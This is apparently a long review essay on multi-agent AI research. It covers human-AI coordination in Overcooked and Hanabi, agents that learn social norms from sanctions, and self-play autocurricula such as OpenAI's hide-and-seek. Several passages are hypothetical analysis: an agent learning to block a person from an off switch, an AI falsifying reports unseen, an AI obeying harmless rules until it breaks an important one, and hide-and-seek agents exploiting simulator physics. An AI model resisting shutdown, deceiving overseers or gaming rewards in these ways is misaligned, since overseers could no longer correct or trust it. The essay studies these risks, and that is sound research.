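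Good advice may also come too late. A commitment deters a rival because its maker cannot easily withdraw it, which also makes it hard to change when better advice becomes available. Suppose a government gives an automated system irrevocable orders to retaliate unless a rival accepts certain terms, and a much better adviser becomes available a year later. The adviser may see that the terms are incompatible with the rival's own commitments, but the government can no longer change the orders.

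Clifton therefore proposes working on the starting conditions. Early aligned systems and their overseers do not need to have solved bargaining, as long as they reason well enough to avoid catastrophic commitments while they learn more. This work could produce an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in AI systems. Much of the work is conceptual, but experiments could test individual rules. For example, a rule of delaying commitments might prevent clashes among agents that all follow it but leave them open to exploitation by an agent that commits first.

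## Whether cooperation learned among artificial agents extends to human partners

The overseers in Clifton's proposal would have to work with the systems they oversee, but nearly all the experiments so far involve only artificial agents. An agent that cooperates perfectly with copies of itself can still fail to cooperate with a person who wants the same outcome.

### Private conventions

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking. Each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so always choosing A and always choosing B are equally good conventions. During self-play, an agent and its copy both choose A with probability $p$, and they match with probability

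$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses A with probability $p$ earns $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ on average when it plays with its copy. This average is 1/2 when $p$ is 1/2 and rises to 1 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so training turns a slight initial preference for one option into always choosing it. An agent that settles on A earns 1 in every game with its copy, so its training score does not show that it would earn 0 in every game with a person who always chooses B.

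The agent also gets no practice at repairing a mismatch, because its copy has the same habit. Repair would be easy over several rounds. If the agent chose at random until it matched the person and then kept that choice, it would miss one round on average. But not every repair rule works, because two players who both copy each other's last choice can swap forever without matching.

Harder tasks contain many such choices. If success depends on five independent conventions with two options each, two strangers who chose at random will agree on all five in only one of every 32 pairings, on average.

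Self-play produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but it failed with human partners. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects a payoff of 3, and a human mistake raises its payoff to 7. In the shared-payoff game, the agent counts on the human to help it reach a payoff of 8, and a human mistake leaves both with 1.

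### Overcooked

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a gridworld kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns a shared reward of 20. The game has five kitchen layouts, including a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and another where neither can finish a soup alone.

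The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They split these games in half and trained a model on each half to imitate the players. One model served as a training partner for agents, and the other stood in for a person in tests. The researchers then compared agents trained in self-play, in a population of three, and with the partner model. The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the partner model did far better with the stand-in.

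Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model earned more than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p < 0.01$).

This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed 41 of about 300 games before the analysis. Some were broken, but in many the participants obstructed the agent, apparently to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$).

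People also adapted, which the stand-in could not do. In a ring-shaped kitchen the cooks have to circle in the same direction, and the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction. They would "keep colliding until the human gives way". The team's score then recovers, so a decent score can mean that the person has learned to work around the agent's habits.

### Other-Play

Other-Play is designed to remove private conventions without human data. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a score of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which. If both players pick one of the nine at random, they match 1/9 of the time and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the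 only one that both can identify, so they score 0.9 by choosing it.

The algorithm finds such choices by making arbitrary labels useless. A designer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing of substance. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the team's expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. A habit such as "pull the third lever" fails, because the third lever for one agent is a different lever for the other.

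Hu and colleagues tested a training method called Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Pairs of agents trained by ordinary self-play invented codes. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the five colours independently for each agent, which makes it hard to attach a secret meaning to one colour.

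| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard. It helped because it encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards instead of codes.

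Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so its performance with other agents poorly predicted its performance with people. The Other-Play score is also modest, since an earlier hand-coded agent had averaged about 15 with people, although the participants were different.

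Other-Play can't help when no option stands out, so in the game with A and B, two strangers still match only half the time. It also ignores labels that people use. A person facing ten levers might pull the first one because it is first, and an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever would then get nothing.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Another approach is to train an agent with many partners that have different habits. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, do this in two stages:

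1. They train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random starting points, and save each one when it is untrained, when it reaches half its final reward and when it is fully trained. This gives 96 partners.
2. They freeze these partners and train a new agent to earn as much as possible with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Training the partners separately gives them different conventions, and including versions saved earlier in training gives them different levels of skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. The table shows average deliveries in Overcooked with and without the earlier versions in the pool.

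| Test partner | Full pool | Only fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with unskilled partners more than doubled the agent's score with the human model. Presumably an agent that has trained only with experts hasn't learned how to respond when another cook stands still.

In tests with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, teams that included a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with any of the other agents ($p < 0.001$). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, although their preference for it over an agent trained with a human model was only barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$). One participant remarked that some partners knew to move around people, while others got stuck until people moved.

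Strouse and colleagues beat the approach of Carroll and colleagues without training on human data. But they trained their version of that approach on only half of five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as much data as the original used. Training with varied artificial partners can therefore beat training on a small amount of human data, but a larger amount might have closed the gap.

### Human-AI coordination in 2025 and 2026

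Both methods produce agents that specialize in the kitchen they trained on and fail in others. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play, for example, would have to train again with a new pool of partners for each new kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training on arbitrary kitchens might force an agent to learn more general ways of coordinating, even in self-play. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens.

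Training agents on layouts that keep changing could help them cooperate with new partners, and the simplest test of this method shows why. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they occupy different goal squares. If the goals are always at the top and bottom, the pair can succeed with a private convention such as "I go up, you go down." If the goals and starting positions change every episode, that convention no longer works, and each agent has to learn to choose a goal based on where the goals and its partner are. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, where an ideal partner would score 0.955. When playing Overcooked with people, they scored higher than agents trained with a varied population of partners, and participants rated them above agents trained by any of the other methods.

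Agents trained in varied environments can still learn conventions that new partners do not share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by the method of Jha and colleagues coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, they earned about half as much reward as agents trained first on varied environments and then with a varied pool of partners. The combined method also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of the partner's action.

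In the human study, 73 people played two Overcooked kitchens with six kinds of agent. The combined method earned the highest average return, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Four of the other five agents had trained on these exact kitchens, but the combined method had not. Zhang and colleagues also report that almost all of the more than 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked vary only the partners, not the kitchen, so progress on one kitchen may have been weak evidence of progress on coordination in general.

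Artificial agents still cooperate less well with people than with each other. In a study with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and attributed this to differences in the participants' experience with the game. Many studies avoid the expense of human tests by using models that imitate human players. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers such models as standard test partners for Hanabi, but still describes coordination with people as an open problem. In Overcooked, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitation models captured only some of the ways people divided the cooking and serving. An agent can therefore do well with an imitation model but fail with people who play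 in ways the model doesn't cover.

Human experts have private conventions too. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi agents built partly from human data played better with a range of strangers than human experts did. But the experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, did better with one another than with the agents.

Language-model agents should have an advantage because they learn many human conventions from text before they meet a partner, and they can ask the person what to do. But they still have to work out what a particular person is doing at the moment. In *MindZero* (2026), 12 students did household tasks in a simulated apartment with an AI helper. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, slowed them down on two of the four tasks. After training to infer what the person was trying to do, the same model sped them up on all four. Twelve students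 are too few to say much about the size of the benefit, but the result shows that an AI helper can make people slower than they would be alone.

Other tests of language models leave out part of the difficulty of cooperating with people. *NestRL* (2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol as a cook and gives it a written description of the kitchen and summaries of earlier games, but its partners are simulated. *CausalPlan* (2025) also uses imitation models in place of people. The agent in *DPMT* (2025) plays with people in real time but chooses among 21 ready-made actions, such as cooking a particular soup, so the language model doesn't have to handle much of the step-by-step movement that made earlier agents collide with people.

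Developers could also bring private conventions back by training several language models together on a shared score. Like the score in Hanabi, it would not reward the models for remaining understandable to outsiders.

### When people's interests differ from the agent's

All players in Overcooked and Hanabi share the same goal, so a failure reflects a lack of skill rather than unwillingness to cooperate. In a mixed-motive game, a person also has to judge what goal the agent is pursuing.

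McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this with the Coin Game, where players defect by taking coins of each other's colour. They trained some agents to be selfish and others to be prosocial, aiming for an equal distribution of reward. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents and rated how warm and competent they seemed.

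Participants saw the prosocial agents as warmer and preferred them. Their ratings of warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than the points they had scored with each agent. In the first two studies, participants were slightly less likely to prefer an agent they saw as competent. This may be partly because a clumsy selfish agent steals fewer coins, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for participants' scores.

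People may state preferences to please the experimenter, so the third study had 301 people actually choose, after one game, whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Each additional unit of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while perceived competence made no clear difference. Ratings of warmth and competence explained about 24% of the variation in this choice by the researchers' measure, compared with 10% for the score.

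These agents had trained only in self-play, yet people could cooperate with the prosocial ones, so self-play does not always prevent cooperation with humans. People could probably cooperate with them because the cooperative rule, to take only coins of one's own colour, is visible in the game and does not depend on a convention known only to the agents.

But an agent that people like can still be exploited. One participant described stealing a partner's coins "because it was easy" and feeling bad about it. Others felt guilty about agents that were too nice, while the selfish agents made people angry, and one was angry enough to want to erase the character from the game. Guilt may restrain some people, but an owner could not rely on it to protect an agent that never retaliates. An agent that does retaliate to defend its owner's interests may seem cold to the people it deals with.

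People may also hold machines to different standards of fairness. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) asked 2,658 participants to judge how a language model or a human should split money on someone's behalf. Participants considered a low offer more inappropriate when it came from a machine, but they did not consider it more appropriate to reject that offer, even though the recipient can punish unfairness this way in one of the games. An agent that copied typical human offers could therefore seem unfair to people who still felt they ought to accept them. Participants judged what is appropriate in a single exchange, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake over many rounds. An agent that has to fit into a community would need to learn what people expect of it, which may differ from what they expect of each other.

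### Speed, power and the ability to refuse

Laboratory games give the person and the agent nearly the same abilities. In the cooking game, both players can carry one item, move one square at a time and block each other's path. Researchers sometimes also remove the machine's natural advantages. In the human tests of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agents could act only as often as a person can. The Hanabi agents tested with experts paused before moving, partly to hide that they were machines. These choices make comparisons of coordination skill fair, but they don't show what happens when an agent makes hundreds of decisions before the person has understood the first.

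When an agent has more power than a person, the person may cooperate even on poor terms. In the Coin Game, the choice to stay was informative because playing alone was an option. Suppose a joint project yields 10 and a person could earn 3 alone. An agent that wants to keep its partner must leave the person at least 3. If the person could earn only 1 alone, the agent can keep 9 and the person will still take part. A high rate of continued use is therefore weak evidence of good treatment when people depend on the system or when an employer or government has chosen it for them.

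Being able to reject an agent is also different from being able to correct it. Participants in the Coin Game could reject an agent after a round, but they could not change its aims or stop it during the round. Cooks in the early Overcooked studies could only move and handle objects. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that measuring people's preferences does not solve the problem of keeping AI under human control. Strouse and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee that an agent's policy fits its partner's preferences or welfare, or that the shared goal is harmless.

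Better coordination could even make correction harder. Suppose a kitchen had a switch that ended the game, and a person walked towards it with five soups still to be delivered. An agent rewarded only for deliveries would stand to lose a reward of 100, and blocking the corridor would take only a few steps, so an agent trained in that kitchen would have a reason to learn to block. Even without a switch, a person who stands in the way as a protest looks much like an incompetent cook. Fictitious Co-Play agents have learned to deliver soups whether or not their partner helps, and they manage 8.6 deliveries with a partner that acts at random.

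The participants who deliberately got in the agent's way in 2019 came closest to testing this, but the researchers reasonably excluded them because the study was about teamwork. A study of control would include such participants and could let people cancel an order, change the recipe or stop the game, even if doing so lowered the score. The researchers could then count how often the agent complied.

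## Learning social norms from sanctions as a model for alignment

Some researchers want AI systems to learn from signs of disapproval, such as a cook blocking an agent's way in protest. A system would learn which conduct a community approves of and which it punishes, then fit in, much as a newcomer to a town does.

An assistant that learns norms from sanctions may act differently from one that learns only what its user wants, which is the more familiar approach to alignment. In the restaurant example of Trivedi and colleagues, an assistant that knows only its user's preferences sends two booking requests, but one that learns from sanctions would send one if restaurants turned away customers who book twice. Norms like this mostly rule out certain conduct and leave the assistant free to pursue its user's goal in other ways. Norms also settle questions on which individuals may have no preference,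 such as which side of the road to drive on.

### Agents that learn what their group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, built for gridworlds. The agents cannot see one another's rewards or policies, which rival companies would probably keep private, but they can see every sanction. When another agent is within range of its beam, an agent either fires, which counts as disapproval, or does not, which counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the beam to a car horn, since people can honk at self-driving cars as easily as at each other.

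Each agent has a classifier and a policy. The classifier takes what an agent saw when it had the chance to fire and predicts whether it fired, learning from all such chances in the group. The policy learns from the game's reward plus a bonus:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi(o) \ge 1/2 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi(o) < 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire.} \end{cases}$$

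Here $o$ is what the agent sees and $\Psi(o)$ is the classifier's output. The bonus gives agents a motive to punish what their group punishes, but no direct motive to obey. They learn to obey to avoid being hit. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and another soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and subtracts 10 from its reward.

Hits are rare, so the researchers gave hits and non-hits equal total weight when they trained the classifier. With this weighting, the best possible classifier outputs

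$$\Psi(c) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{hit})}{P(c \mid \text{hit}) + P(c \mid \text{no hit})}$$

for conduct $c$, which is at least 1/2 exactly when $P(\text{hit} \mid c) \ge P(\text{hit})$. The bonus therefore encourages agents to punish anything that the group already punishes more often than average. Suppose agents fire at 1% of all chances, but at 2% of chances to hit a free rider. Free riders escape 98% of the time, yet every agent now has a reason to fire at them. Small accidents in early, nearly random play can grow into a norm this way, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

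The agents played two games in which a group has to divide up work and also agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant 384 berry sites in red, green or blue. Half the agents earn a reward of 2 from a red berry and 1 from any other, while the other half earn 2 from a green berry and 1 from any other. Berries grow faster at a site when more sites share its colour. The table shows what an empty field would yield per step if all agents then ate equal shares.

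| Colours planted | New berries | Average reward per berry | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| All red or all green | 0.37 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples don't grow if the agents clear both kinds equally. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and grey usually indicates a free rider.

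Groups with the classifier and bonus did better than ordinary learners in both games. In Allelopathic Harvest they planted more than half the field in one colour, on average over 20 training runs, and in Cleanup they concentrated on one kind of pollution. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so they did better because they chose different targets, not because they fired less. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers to red or green, so a norm can be poor even when it is much better than no norm (see table).

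In further runs in Cleanup, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents that learned from public sanctions. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, the group's return rose early and then fell sharply, so the researchers froze the classifier partway through. They suggest that once punishment has suppressed an offence, the classifier may get no more examples of it and stop classifying it as an offence.

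### A taboo on harmless berries

Vinitsky and colleagues let agents discover what to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) instead fixed the rules and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them.

Eight agents at a time gather berries of 24 colours, and each berry gives a reward of 4. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to earn only 1 from every berry. By then it has eaten many others, so it can hardly tell which one did the harm. Some populations were trained without taboos, some with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some with that taboo and a second one on a harmless berry. When an agent breaks a taboo, the others see it change colour, but it can't see the change itself. An agent gains 15 for hitting a marked agent and loses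 20 for hitting an unmarked one. The target loses 35 either way, so even a correct punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20.

Populations with one taboo learned to avoid the poison, while those without taboos never did. Populations with two taboos learned faster and spent less time poisoned. In the middle of training, this benefit outweighed the losses from the extra punishment. The second taboo significantly raised the collective return in two of ten training periods, after correction for multiple comparisons. Late in training, it no longer raised the collective return.

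Köster and colleagues explain the result as an effect of practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the second taboo gives agents more chances to learn enforcement. Agents have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but they learn faster when punishment is prompt and reliable. An earlier manuscript of the study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, supports this explanation. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later ($r = -0.79$). The correlation was weaker with two taboos ($r = -0.50$) and not quite statistically significant. The researchers also tested single agents in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos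 avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent more.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the first version of this work, tested the second taboo in variations of the game. The taboo tended to help more when there were more colours or the poison took longer to act, though not consistently. It helped most with eight players, the standard setting.

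I would be careful about drawing lessons for alignment from this experiment. The game defined the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so it shows how agents learn to uphold given rules but not how they discover a community's rules. The experiment also tested only one harmless taboo, and the drawbacks of a larger number could outweigh the benefit of the practice.

### Why pointless rules can be informative

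*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already proposed a different benefit. The paper calls a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much it means to the people who follow it. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men smoke their arrows' feathers, use only dark ones, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips they took 402 arrows and used 9. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out what helps an arrow fly would drop these practices. But the practices are rules, and the villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers.

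Silly rules, in which the victim of a violation has nothing at stake, can help members judge whether their group still enforces its rules, which makes the group's normative order "legible". In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 100 agents, who can leave the group at any time, meet in random pairs, one as a possible victim and one as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so membership is worthwhile if more than half of the group are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

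A member estimates the share of punishers as $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers it has met, plus starting values that represent its initial belief. Suppose 60% are punishers, but a shock has left members so unsure that they start with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.8$. Meeting one non-punisher then lowers the estimate from 60% to 40%. A member that decided after one encounter would wrongly leave 40% of the time. If it waited for ten encounters, nine of them about silly rules, it would wrongly leave about 17% of the time, and it would have faced an important rule only once.

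In the simulations, members could reconsider before every encounter whether to stay in the group. When 90% of encounters concerned silly rules and being a punisher lowered a member's payoff only slightly, about 75% of groups survived the shock, with around 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, so that staying was a mistake, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But when members already knew roughly what share of the group were punishers, silly rules only lowered payoffs and made collapse more likely.

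Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI system needs to distinguish important rules from silly ones. Otherwise it would expect dress codes to differ as little from place to place as speed limits do, and in an emergency it would be as ready to break an important rule as a silly one. They also ask whether having many AI systems that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would make it harder for people to tell whether others still enforce the rules.

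### Appropriateness and language models

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) extend this way of thinking to language models. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A norm exists when strangers share a convention of approving or disapproving of some conduct. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, but not others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

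Under this theory, an AI system should do what is appropriate in its setting, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues reject the usual picture of alignment, in which an AI system carries out the intent of one person, or of a society with one underlying objective. They argue that societies work despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts, and they suspect that trying to align everyone with one objective would let one group impose its values on others.

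Leibo and colleagues model people as choosing their conduct roughly as a language model chooses words, by producing a likely continuation of what came before. This would explain why people follow norms automatically, and why norms depend on context and can be arbitrary. It also suggests that language models learn many norms from human text. In 2016, safety researchers worried that the designer of a cleaning robot would have to write into its reward that it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone, and a user can tell it to act like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues expect it to fail by no longer acting in its role, for example when a user tricks it into ignoring its restrictions.

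However, a model can know a norm without following it. Further training by reward can change what a model does with its knowledge. Language models that Piche and colleagues trained this way became greedy in all three of their games. Punishment doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, players could pay to reward or punish one another, but models trained to reason still cooperated less than ordinary ones.

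That experiment shows how models use sanctions, but it doesn't test whether they can learn an unfamiliar norm from them. To test that, researchers could put a language model in a community with an invented rule it cannot know from text, and let it see only who gets punished. They could then check whether it follows the rule, whether it still does so when nobody is watching, and how soon it stops after the community drops the rule.

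### Whose norms, and who can enforce them

Sanctions can sustain almost any conduct, including cruelty. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for modelling human societies, but it is a serious drawback in a method for making AI safe. Leibo and colleagues also accept that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour, and add that people can change norms by acting together.

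Distinguishing important rules from silly ones would help a system decide which to follow when it can't follow them all. But sanctions alone don't reveal the difference. In the berry game, eating the harmless taboo berry brings the same punishment as eating the poisonous one. The system would also need information about what helps or harms people, so much of the problem of learning what people value would remain.

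Norms also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on a record of a society's norms, such as children's stories, may perpetuate norms that people have recently abandoned. The frozen classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues is especially vulnerable to this because it cannot learn that the group's norms have changed. Language models have an advantage, since people can describe a new norm to them.

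Communities disagree about what to punish, and even their rules about how to punish vary substantially, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. Defenders of norm learning see this variation as a reason to learn norms locally. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could use records of sanctions to adapt to each city's driving habits. This works less well when people in the same city disagree, because the classifier merges all sanctions into one standard, and a few active punishers can set that standard if everyone else stays passive. Leibo and colleagues would reply that communities have ways to settle these disputes, such as the moderators of an online forum. The gridworld agents have no such mechanism, so they cannot appeal against a norm.

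Conduct that nobody sees goes unpunished. An agent that cares only about reward gains by breaking a rule if

$$g > pL,$$

where $g$ is what it gains from the offence, $p$ the chance of punishment and $L$ the loss if punished. In the berry game, a harmless taboo berry is worth 4 and a punishment costs 35, so eating the berry pays whenever $p$ is below about 11%. Agents there can't easily hide an offence because they change colour, and Vinitsky and colleagues concede that their classifier depends on a visible cue of this sort. An AI system that falsifies a report may leave no such trace. Leibo and colleagues offer a possible answer by comparing a chatbot to a moderator of its own output, which has to apply the community's standards before anyone else sees the result. For this to work, the habit must survive when breaking the rule would pay. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues provide no evidence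 that it would, because their bonus rewards them only for punishing others correctly.

Power reduces an agent's loss from punishment, $L$. If an agent could keep $L$ below 4, it would gain by eating the taboo berry even if it were always caught. An AI system with copies in many places might likewise lose little when one community shuts it out. Developers could respond by training the system to dislike disapproval itself, so that its loss no longer depends on how much people can hurt it. The safety value of this cooperative disposition would depend on whether training produced it reliably.

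A powerful system could also change the norms. Suppose a community of 16 learns norms as the gridworld agents do. Fifteen members punish 1% of all conduct at random, and the sixteenth punishes everyone who criticises it. If all have equal chances to punish, critics are punished about 7% of the time, well above the average for other conduct. The classifier therefore treats criticism as an offence, and the other members get a bonus for punishing critics too.

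Leibo and colleagues hold that no individual acting alone can change the norms among strangers. This is plausible for one person among millions, but thousands of copies of one AI system could act together. Leibo and colleagues also stress that it is humans who judge whether an AI system behaves appropriately. An AI system designed on this principle could learn only from human sanctions. AI systems would then have no direct say in their own norms, although they could still try to persuade the people who do.

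Silly rules might at least provide an early warning. If an AI system stopped following harmless customs, people could see, before it broke an important rule, that their disapproval no longer influenced it. But the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that group members always signal truthfully whether they are punishers, whereas an AI system that planned to break an important rule would have good reason to follow all the harmless ones until then.

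## Self-play and competition as sources of unplanned capabilities and motives

In the berry game, the agents learned to avoid the conduct that the designers chose to punish. Agents that train against one another can also learn things that nobody chose, because each agent's progress changes the task the others face. This kind of competition has produced skills that surprised the researchers who set it up. It may also produce unwanted motives, such as a willingness to give up reward to make a rival worse off.

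### How rivals set each other new tasks

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, start from a game for one player, who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. Add an opponent who places white stones in turn, and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia. An autocurriculum is a sequence of new tasks that learners create for one another in this way:

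1. One agent finds a better strategy.
2. Its rivals' old strategies now earn less, so their rewards favour a change.
3. The rivals learn a reply.
4. The reply makes the first agent's strategy worse, and that agent has to learn again.

No agent needs any curiosity for this to work. Each follows its own reward, and new situations arise because the others have changed.

Self-play can stall. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it stops almost immediately because defection is the best reply to either move. It can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A always plays rock, B learns paper, A learns scissors, B learns rock, and so on until A returns to rock. Agents can cycle in richer games too if they forget how to beat an old strategy, because that strategy can then return. Successful training methods therefore keep a large and varied set of earlier versions as opponents. This prevents agents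 from going backwards, but to keep improving they still need a game with more strategies to discover. In rock-paper-scissors, every move earns the same on average against an equal mixture of the three, so agents have nothing left to learn.

The self-play loop may also fail to start. According to *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), agents learn from winning only if they sometimes win by chance, and simulated humanoids that cannot yet stand rarely do. The agents therefore received a reward for basic movement at first, which shrank to zero over the first 10–15% of training.

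Cooperation can also create a sequence of new tasks. In Harvest, an envious agent can save the orchard by fining those who overpick, but each fine lowers its own reward by 1, so every agent would rather leave the fining to others. Rewarding the enforcers creates a further problem, because someone has to provide the rewards. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma generally creates another.

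### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum, a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated physical world with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. They can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

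At each step, every hider gets +1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Agents lose 10 for straying too far outside the play area. An episode has 240 steps, and for the first 40% of them the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward. Agents get no reward for touching boxes or ramps. They all learn by self-play, using the same policy but different observations.

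| New strategy | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Few |
| Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
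| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

These figures are approximate. Elsewhere the paper gives 132 million episodes for the hiders' defence against ramps.

The researchers had expected that defence to be the last stage. They had not foreseen "box surfing", in which an agent stands on a box, holds it and moves with it. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground. Hiders also sometimes fled the play area behind boxes or exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

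In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The designers had not thought of this strategy, which broke no rule and exploited no flaw in the physics.

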